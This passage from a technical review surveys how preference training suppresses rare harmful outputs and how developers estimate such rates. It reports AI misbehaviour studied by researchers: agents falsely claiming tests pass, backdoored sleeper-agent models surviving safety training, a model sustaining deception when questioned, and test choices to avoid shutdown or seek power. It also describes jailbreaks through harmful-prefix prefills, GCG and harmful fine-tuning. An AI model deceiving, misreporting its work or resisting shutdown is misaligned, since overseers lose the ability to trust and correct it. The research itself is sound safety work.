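(1/f) × (r(y) − q) × ∇log π(y)

Only the worst-scoring samples contribute to the update. Training on these alone from the start can fail, because the policy must also learn from its successes. For example, if 10% of responses are harmful and all score −9, the worst 5% have identical scores and the update is zero. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with a model fine-tuned on good examples, train on whole batches at first, and gradually narrow the training to the worst samples.

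The experiments tested the method on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, or online comments without toxicity. The method's advantage over ordinary RLHF was largest on the most hostile prompts, but the paper also reports better results across all prompts. This seems to conflict with the usual finding that focusing on the worst cases lowers average performance. The reason may be that bad outputs were common in these tasks, which left much room for improvement on the hard prompts. High scores didn't guarantee good writing. In one of the paper's examples, a review called a film awful and then immediately called it fantastic, yet scored far higher than the RLHF model's continuation.

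When harm is rare, CVaR training wastes most of its samples, discarding 95% of them with f = 5%. In the earlier example, with batches of 4,096 and one harmful response in 10,000, it keeps about 205 samples per batch. Usually none of these is harmful, and the update then makes the lowest-reward safe responses less likely. In the toy case, CVaR with f = 5% would make harm decline 20 times faster once it was rarer than 5%, but the decline would still follow 1/t.

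A small f can also make a model needlessly cautious. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that a setting suitable for medical advice could make casual conversation or creative writing less helpful or less varied. They train one policy that takes f as an input, so an operator can choose a level of caution for each use without retraining. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable policy performed about as well as policies trained separately for each level. However, the method samples from the policy it is training, so it is no better than Chaudhary and colleagues' method at finding harmful outputs that the policy rarely produces.

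### Making harmful samples more common with adversarial prompts

Developers can instead change the prompts to make harmful responses more frequent. If the policy answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 samples, a group of 16 responses has a 0.16% chance of including a harmful one. If a jailbreak raises the rate to one in ten, the chance is 81%, so ordinary RLHF will usually have a harmful response to penalise.

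Using adversarial prompts shifts the work to finding them. In Zhao and colleagues' robustness test, GCG ran for 250 steps and considered 512 candidates at each, or 128,000 per request. The policy also becomes safer on these prompts as it trains, so harmful samples become rare again and someone has to find new attacks. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining adversarial prompts with a learned proposal that finds the remaining bad outputs.

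A penalty learned on adversarial prompts must still generalise to ordinary ones. But it may generalise too far, so that a model trained mostly on attacks refuses harmless requests that resemble them. Mixing in ordinary prompts, as Zhao and colleagues did, should reduce that risk.

### How hard it is to find a rare behaviour

RePULSe works only if its proposal can find bad outputs more efficiently than ordinary sampling. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested methods for this kind of search. For each of 20 prompts, they drew 50 million short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model, and used simple text rules to label seven behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. From these they built 21 tasks, in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

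For each task, a method had to build a sampler that showed the behaviour at least 10% of the time. The researchers then measured how closely the sampler's successful outputs matched the real examples, checking both that they covered all the ways the model shows the behaviour and that they didn't include examples the model itself would almost never write.

No method produced samples close to the real ones with little compute. Writing a system prompt that asks for the behaviour takes little compute, but such methods stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, when their samples were still far from the real ones. Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, but someone first has to find those examples by ordinary sampling. None of the more sophisticated training methods from earlier papers was more efficient than this simple fine-tuning, and on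 the rarest behaviours they often failed because they found too few examples to learn from.

In one task, the model swore in about one in 18,000 answers to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged". A sampler fine-tuned with 3.7 million runs, enough to find about 200 real examples, had divergences of 3.1 and 4.3 in the two directions. A sampler built from a selected prompt took only 19,000 runs, but both its divergences were about 25. A divergence of 25 means the typical real example is about 70 billion times less likely under the sampler than it should be.

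Prompts and similar techniques still gave unfaithful samples on larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two more serious behaviours that needed an AI judge. The small model encouraged a user to commit suicide in about 2 of 10,000 responses, and even when the researchers explicitly instructed it to do so, the rate never reached the 10% threshold.

These results don't directly contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, because Xun and colleagues tested contrastive twist learning, the technique behind RePULSe's proposal, but not RePULSe itself. They kept the model frozen and trained a small add-on network, whereas RePULSe trains a whole second language model.

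The task is also different in three ways that matter:

- **The model.** PosteriorBench samples from a model that doesn't change. RePULSe's policy changes while the proposal is learning, which makes the target harder to follow, but it also lets the proposal start when bad outputs are fairly common and keep up as they become rare.
- **The feedback.** PosteriorBench tells a method only whether a response shows the behaviour. A reward model also indicates which of two harmless responses is closer to being bad, so RePULSe can learn something before it has found any bad output. Zhao and colleagues' own limited tests with a yes-or-no target gave worse results.
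- **The purpose.** PosteriorBench asks for a faithful picture of how the model misbehaves. RePULSe needs only useful negative examples, so it can tolerate some distortion. But if the proposal misses a type of harm, training doesn't directly reduce it.

The benchmark therefore doesn't settle whether RePULSe works, but it gives a reason to doubt that the method would scale to very rare behaviours that a reward model can't score by degrees. To take one of Xun and colleagues' examples, an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't, so there may be no partial score to guide the search towards that behaviour.

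### Behaviour behind a trigger

All these methods look for bad responses to prompts the developer already has. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied the case where the developer lacks the prompt that produces the bad response. They trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the input. As *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, the hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training.

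This is unsurprising given the theory. Suppose a model writes secure code unless the prompt contains a certain eight-digit number. If that number never appears in the training prompts, RLHF or DPO could remove the behaviour only if their effects generalised from other prompts. A random guess would match the number once in 100 million attempts, a thousand times less often than the rarest behaviours in PosteriorBench occur.

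Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less during tests but still did so when the trigger appeared. A developer would have seen the rate of harmful outputs fall and concluded that the training had worked.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their work shows that training can fail to remove such a behaviour, but not that ordinary training creates one. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites later tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on a naturally trained model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. After acting deceptively, the model sometimes kept up the deception when asked about it. The deception persisted within a conversation, so the tests don't show whether further training would have removed the tendency.

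### When the rare action is the right one

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which a rare response is the best one rather than a harmful one. They trained small language models from scratch on millions of text games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how rare this switch from key to hammer was in the training games. They then applied GRPO and recorded whether the model learned to switch.

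GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose attempts all receive the same reward, so a group can teach the model to use the hammer only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. If each attempt does so with probability s, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Summing this probability over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of *successful groups*, which the researchers calculated before training began.

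The expected number of successful groups predicted the outcome of 400 runs. Half the runs learned to switch when this number was about 35, compared with one in ten at 10 and nine in ten at 80. Near the threshold, most models learned to switch either for all nine test rules or for none.

Large groups can be wasteful because extra successes fall in groups that already have one. Suppose one game in 20 has a changed lock, and an attempt at such a game succeeds with the hammer 2% of the time. Then 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 give about 99 groups with at least one success, while the same number in groups of 256 gives only 20. In the experiment, the model learned to switch in nine of ten runs with groups of 4, and in one of ten with groups of 256.

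The same count applies to rare harm if every safe response gets the same reward. A developer who can estimate how often the training prompts produce harmful outputs can therefore predict how many useful groups a run will have. Repeating prompts also helps, because each repetition is a new chance to sample the rare response. Showing the models the same 400 games eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one of ten to all ten.

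The threshold of 35 for good actions doesn't carry over to penalising harmful responses. Learning can speed up when GRPO rewards a good action, because the action becomes more common and leads to more successes, but penalising a harmful response slows learning by making the next one harder to find. Even for good actions, the threshold depends on the set-up. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled it, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. The largest model had only 85 million parameters, and the researchers didn't test PPO.

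The runs that failed to learn are also relevant to harm, because they show how much training lowered the probability of an action that was already rare. In models trained on examples where at most one decision in 232 was a switch to the hammer after two failures, GRPO lowered the probability of that switch by between a quarter and a half. The switch was the right choice in these games, but training happened to discourage it, as it would a harmful response. A comparable reduction would take a harmful response from one in 10,000 to between one in 13,000 and one in 20,000, which is a small improvement for a full training run.

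Generalisation was stronger in the runs that succeeded. In one of them, the model never tried the alternative tool for a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The rules shared a structure, and the models had learned them together. The effect of penalising one kind of harm might spread as widely to other kinds that share its mechanism, but a behaviour with its own trigger may not share that mechanism.

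### Starting from recorded mistakes

A command-line agent may take dozens of steps before it reaches the point where it tends to go wrong, so repeatedly sampling whole tasks to reproduce the mistake takes a lot of compute. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead records mistakes and starts training just before them.

Qwen3.5-4B first attempted 2,017 command-line tasks. One AI model flagged 12,746 steps that were likely to cause failure and corrected them so that the agent could continue. Another sorted the flagged steps into types, eight of which accounted for 52% of the flagged steps. The most common type was false claims about tests, such as reporting that they pass without running them.

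For training, the researchers started a fresh copy of the task's environment, replayed the commands that had led up to a mistake, and let the agent continue from there. They could exactly reproduce only about a third of the sampled starting points. The agent earned a reward only if it both passed the task's tests and was confirmed by a judge model to have avoided the original mistake. Without the second condition, an agent that skipped its checks and happened to be right would still earn a reward.

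The researchers measured four misbehaviours on 20 new starting points each, with 16 samples per starting point. On average, MiRL reduced them by 43% according to one judge and 57% according to another. The rate of false claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to the other. A comparison model, TMax-4B, trained on far more tasks but rewarded only for passing tests, made false claims 22.5% and 28.4% of the time according to the same two judges, respectively.

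Because MiRL's reward was strict, 42% of its groups earned no reward and contributed nothing to training, compared with 27% for ordinary training on randomly chosen tasks. MiRL cost about twice as much as the two closest alternatives but scored higher on both benchmarks. The results come from one training run per version and a single base model.

One of the four misbehaviours, printing a binary file as text, was already rare in the original agent. It occurred in about 5% of samples, even from starting points where the agent had made this mistake before, and the rate was still about 5% after MiRL. At that rate, roughly half of all groups of 16 would contain no example to penalise, compared with fewer than one in 100 for false claims about tests. This rarity may explain the lack of progress, although 320 test samples are too few to detect a small improvement. Rewarding only the final result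 did worse, with the rate in TMax-4B rising from 4.1% to 21.9%.

The mistakes MiRL targeted were common in ordinary use, and even the least frequent of the eight types appeared in 7% of the tasks. To train against a mistake that happens once in a million tasks, a developer would first need to record it happening. A single recording could then supply many training samples if the agent is reasonably likely to repeat the mistake from the same starting point.

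## Studies of what changes inside the model

Training can make a behaviour rare by removing the model's ability to produce it, or by leaving that ability intact but making the model use it less. Sampled responses don't distinguish the two cases. Two models may each swear once in 10,000 responses even though one would be much easier to push back into swearing. Researchers have therefore compared models' weights and internal activity before and after training. Most of this work concerns toxic language and DPO, in models of at most 8 billion parameters.

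### Finding directions linked to toxic text

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that becomes the hidden embedding after the last layer. Much of what a layer adds comes from its MLP block (multilayer perceptron), which contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a *key vector* k and a *value vector* v. For a hidden state x, the block adds

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

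The activation m is large when the hidden state matches the neuron's key, and the neuron then moves the hidden state in the direction of its value vector v. A neuron whose value vector points towards the unembeddings of swear words therefore makes swearing more likely whenever it is active.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They first trained a *linear probe*, a single direction whose dot product with the hidden state predicts whether a text is toxic. They split 561,808 labelled online comments between training and validation, and the probe reached 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe. The tokens these vectors promote most include swear words, insults and sexual terms.

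A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also subtracted these directions from the last layer's hidden state while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text. An automated rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. Subtracting the probe direction cut the average score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's value vector cut it to 0.305.

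### What DPO left in place

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 with DPO on paired continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The chosen continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from steering GPT-2 towards the probe direction. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208.

The weights barely changed. Every parameter vector, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic neurons were less active because the hidden states that reached them matched their keys less closely.

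Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons' value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because most neurons are inactive at any moment. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of its contribution. For example, if 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by −0.01 along some direction, the hidden state moves by +1 along that direction.

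The researchers also altered a few of the toxic neurons in the trained model, without retraining it, and the score returned to 0.458. This is better evidence that the capacity survived than the similarity of the weights is, because a short training run at a low learning rate changes the weights little whatever its effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers suspect the KL penalty kept the changes small and widely spread, but they didn't vary β, so the low learning rate could explain this equally well.

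### The most toxic neurons explain little of the change

The toxic neurons became less active after DPO, but this may not be why the model became less toxic. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* using *activation patching*. They took the model from before DPO, set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO, and left the rest of the model alone. If the toxic neurons were responsible, changing only those should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity.

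The table gives average toxicity scores from a different automated rater on the same 1,199 prompts. The fourth column shows the effect of patching the 256 neurons most similar to the probe, and the fifth gives that effect as a share of the total drop under DPO.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
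| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The rest of the drop came from small shifts across the whole network. Yang and colleagues calculated how far each neuron moves the hidden state along the probe direction. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons moved it less towards toxicity, and the others moved it more. The neurons that moved it less fall into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. DPO lowered activations in the two groups whose vectors point towards toxicity and raised them in the two whose vectors point away. In Llama, the four groups are about equal in size.

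Patching all four groups came close to DPO's result or beat it, as the last column shows. This is partly by construction, because the groups include every neuron whose change reduced toxicity and exclude every neuron whose change increased it. A second experiment is more convincing because it used no information from the DPO-trained model. The researchers shifted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, with the sign depending on the neuron's group. Toxicity fell as much as it had under DPO in Llama, and more than it had under DPO in the other three models, but the models also became somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia text.

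Other work supports the view that toxicity isn't confined to a few neurons. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports that suppressing the toxic value vectors lowered toxicity by less than 0.08, although amplifying them raised it quickly. According to *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), a neuron classed as non-toxic can promote toxic words when its activation is negative, so combinations of such neurons can still produce toxic text after the toxic ones are removed. Lee and colleagues found that subtracting one value vector had a large effect, which is compatible with this view because the subtraction acted on the whole hidden state and so also cancelled what other neurons had added in the same direction.

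RLHF may change a model's internals differently from DPO. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on general preference data with six methods, including PPO and DPO. They measured how well a linear probe could tell chosen from rejected responses. The probe did about as well after PPO as before, but it did worse after DPO in two of the three models, apparently because DPO rotated directions that the original model already used. Neither method moved any model's average score on a chat benchmark by more than 0.14 points, so it isn't clear that the internal difference matters for behaviour. The researchers also didn't test harmful outputs or intervene on the directions they found.

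Refusing a request may depend on fewer parts of the network than avoiding swear words does. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) studied four models in *Addition by Subtraction* and report that safe behaviour can depend on a few components, and that retraining can spread it across more of them.

### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, divided the change by position in the response instead of by neuron. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each position k, they gave a chat model and its pretrained base model the request x and the answer's first k − 1 tokens, then compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

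KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5.

Two behavioural tests are consistent with the measure. When Qi and colleagues made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The Llama 2 chat model almost never answered the requests harmfully on its own, but it did so 42.1% of the time when they started its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with the first 40 tokens.

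These tests are stronger evidence than the divergence, which counts every difference between the two models, including differences in style. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favours over the chat model are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The comparison also covers all the training between the base model and the chat model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of DPO more directly, by tracking how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 rejected responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for their staged curriculum, so standard DPO does suppress later tokens, but much less than is possible.

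### Why the change is shallow

Qi and colleagues' explanation for RLHF is a form of sampling rarity. Once the policy nearly always opens with a refusal, training rarely samples, and so rarely penalises, what would follow a harmful opening.

An extension of the earlier toy case shows how this works. Suppose the policy writes a harmful opening with probability p and, after such an opening, continues harmfully with probability q. Each choice has its own pair of logits, there is no KL penalty, and the policy loses a reward of Δ only if it does both. Then

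dp/dt = −2Δ × q × p²(1 − p)²

dq/dt = −2Δ × p × q²(1 − q)²

The factor p in the second equation reflects how rarely training reaches the continuation. The factor (1 − q)² also slows learning when the policy is almost certain to follow a harmful opening with a harmful answer. If p starts at 1% and q at 90%, then by the time p has fallen to 0.01%, q has fallen only to 83%, so harmful openings are a hundred times rarer but each is nearly as likely as before to lead to a harmful answer.

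DPO avoids the sampling problem, because a rejected response contains the later tokens whether or not the policy would write them, but near-certain continuations are still a problem. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the gradient at the start of supervised fine-tuning or DPO. If the base model gives every next token beyond some position a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there is at most a constant times √(2ε). For ε = 0.01, √(2ε) is 0.14. However, the probabilities they measured in two Llama models levelled off at around 0.5, where √(2ε) is 1 and the theorem implies no reduction. They acknowledge that the data support only a softer version of their assumption.

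Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the gradient concentrates on the token positions that determine whether a response is harmful and vanishes at later ones. If so, training should affect later tokens when harmfulness depends on a late detail, such as the quantity of an ingredient. The preference data may add to the problem, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the differences that mark one response in a pair as preferred are often concentrated in its early tokens.

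### Training the model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on the situations that sampling misses. Their *safety recovery examples*, like the training examples in dual-objective optimisation, consist of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They set k to 0 half the time and otherwise drew it evenly from 1 to 100. The resulting text breaks off mid-sentence to refuse, which neither human writers nor the model would normally do. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour.

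| Test | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG attack, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The first two tests closely resemble the training examples, so the improvement on the other two is better evidence of generalisation. That improvement was smaller in the GCG test, where nearly a fifth of attacks still worked.

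A second remedy protects the opening tokens during later fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. Adding a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens limited the rate to 4.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning restored the behaviour with only 100 examples, which is further evidence that safety training had left the underlying ability intact.

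More recent methods try to use information the model already has. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a response, the hidden state at that marker distinguishes harmful from harmless text more clearly as the response goes on. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even though its internal state contains a clear signal that the answer is harmful. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before it decides how to respond. The change from training then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens.

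### From a remaining capacity to a failure rate

A model that can still produce toxic text isn't necessarily defective. It needs much of the same knowledge to moderate comments, translate a threat or write a villain's dialogue. How often it misuses that knowledge depends on how often something activates it, and none of these studies measured that in ordinary use.

Qi and colleagues' 42.1% is the probability of harm given a harmful opening, and doesn't measure how often the model opens that way. A model that does so once in 100 dangerous requests would answer about four in 1,000 of them harmfully. At once in a million, the rate would be about four in ten million. Both models would do equally badly in the test, so distinguishing them would require sampling or some other estimate of how often such openings occur.

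The toxicity studies are less relevant to rare outputs because they used prompts chosen for eliciting toxic text, and average toxicity scores were still around 0.2 after DPO. Yang and colleagues also patched in each neuron's average activation over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. A neuron that became dangerously active on one prompt in 10,000 would hardly affect that average. A direction learned from abusive comments also may not pick up instructions for making a poison, which can be written entirely in polite, ordinary words.

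Internal studies are more useful for suggesting which conditions to test. The changes are concentrated in the first few tokens, which suggests testing replies that have a harmful opening. Those tests exposed failures that ordinary sampling would seldom have reached. This approach works only if researchers can guess the condition. If a behaviour appears only after a trigger, as in the sleeper-agent experiments, and researchers don't know the trigger, comparing activations on prompts without it would probably miss the behaviour too.

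## Deployed systems: estimated rates and developers' reports

Safety tests usually cover hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model may answer billions a day. Developers publish results from these tests when they release a model, and readers have to judge what such a small sample can show about failures much rarer than one in a thousand.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer samples 3,000 responses and finds none harmful. If the true harmful-output rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The developer can therefore rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A model with a rate of 1 in 5,000 would still pass the test 55% of the time. In general, n clean samples rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million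 clean samples.

This calculation assumes that the responses are independent, that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, and that the judge is reliable. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would flag about three in 3,000 even if none were harmful.

A test that takes one answer per prompt can also miss harm that appears only on repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They took one *greedy* answer to each request, choosing the most probable token at every step, and then drew 10,000 random answers.

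| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request in full even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so it isn't a harmful-output rate. It is also sensitive to the judge's errors, since an average of one false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63% of the requests. But if the judge errs equally often on every model, false alarms can explain no more than the 17.9% of requests flagged for Olmo, so most of Llama's 74.0% should be real.

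### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer can learn more from each test prompt by measuring how often it produces harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a response to it shows a given behaviour. Even a query that never produces the behaviour in testing has an elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set, so a small test can forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

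The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that the upper tail of most distributions approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel. It implies a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring test queries, then extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries.

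On this line, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is e^−16, or about one in nine million, for the worst of 100 queries, and e^−12, or one in 163,000, for the worst of 1,000. Since −log p falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase, p should reach e^−9, or one in 8,100, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and e^−6.75, or one in 850, for the worst of 100,000.

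The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% did.

The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were wrong by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Of all the forecasts, 34% were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72% of the time.

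Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because a single run of the model can compute it. The same instructions in different words didn't count. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

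Jones and colleagues also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the probability of at least one harmful response when each of n queries gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful output, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half the error of the bell-curve method.

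The method also worked for risks other than misuse. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular application, and gave Claude multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that Claude would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above 0.5.

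All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the new versions more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

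### Measuring rates too small to sample

Forecasts of this kind need an elicitation probability for each query, and direct sampling is an expensive way to measure small ones. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* instead. They draw responses from a second model, q, that misbehaves more often, and correct for the difference:

estimate = average of h(y) × π(y)/q(y)

Here h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If half of 500 samples are harmful and each harmful one is 5,000 times as likely under q as under the original model, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

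They build q by *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states as it generates text. The vector is the average difference between hidden states on unsafe and safe examples. To keep q close to the original model, they can blend the two models' predictions and switch to the original after the first few tokens. Switching suits models whose safety training mainly affects the opening of a response. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

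Nobody can check the smallest estimates by direct sampling. One estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, and 10,000 samples are far too few to measure a rate that low. The formula is correct on average, but if q almost never writes some kinds of harmful answer, most runs will miss them and the estimate will usually be too low. This is a practical concern because Xun and colleagues found in PosteriorBench that steered models can cover a rare behaviour very poorly.

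Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They start many responses and pause at set points to sort the unfinished texts into groups. They then copy texts in small, promising groups and drop some from large, unpromising ones. Each text has a weight, and the copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged.

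For example, suppose 1,000 unfinished responses each carry a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them look as if they may turn harmful. The method resamples those ten to make a group of 500, and the other 990 to make a second group of 500. The first group still has a total weight of 1%, so each response in it now carries 0.00002. If 25 responses in that group end up harmful and none in the second group do, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002, or one in 2,000.

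The estimate is correct on average no matter how the texts are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues got the best results when they first grouped texts by the model's hidden states, then switched to a harmfulness score once there was enough text to score.

On a small model that writes children's stories, one version's average estimate over 40 runs was within 1% of the reference rate of 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the reference came from about a million direct samples, which at this rate contain only about 13 toxic stories, giving it a standard error of about 28%. The gain in efficiency over direct sampling is more informative. The two best versions in that comparison were about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while grouping by the harmfulness score alone did worse than direct sampling.

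With Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples, the method came closer to the reference than Angell and colleagues' method did on all three harmful requests reported. But two of those requests had harmful-answer rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, which direct sampling can estimate about as precisely with the same number of samples.

A stronger advantage is that developers can widen their definition of harm without sampling again. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their samples, the new estimates stayed within 15% of the reference. Two methods that sample from a specially built distribution estimated less than half the true rate, because their samples were concentrated on outputs that met the original definition.

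While these methods start from a given prompt, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random prompt would make a particular token the model's top choice. Their models had one, two or four layers, small enough to run on about four billion prompts to find the true probabilities. These lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method they tested was limited to 65,536 model runs.

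One approach searches for prompts that produce the token and reweights them, as in importance sampling. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and extrapolates into its tail, without finding a prompt that produces the token. Searching gave better estimates, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets a search often finds no such prompt, and the estimate is then zero. It also reports that extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events because unusually large activations distort the fit.

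Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of harm, and with extrapolation this might not require harmful examples. Training against a search-based estimate does require them, and is essentially adversarial training. Their experiments covered only single tokens, so it is not yet known whether this would work for harmful responses.

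### Early results from InstructGPT and Llama 2

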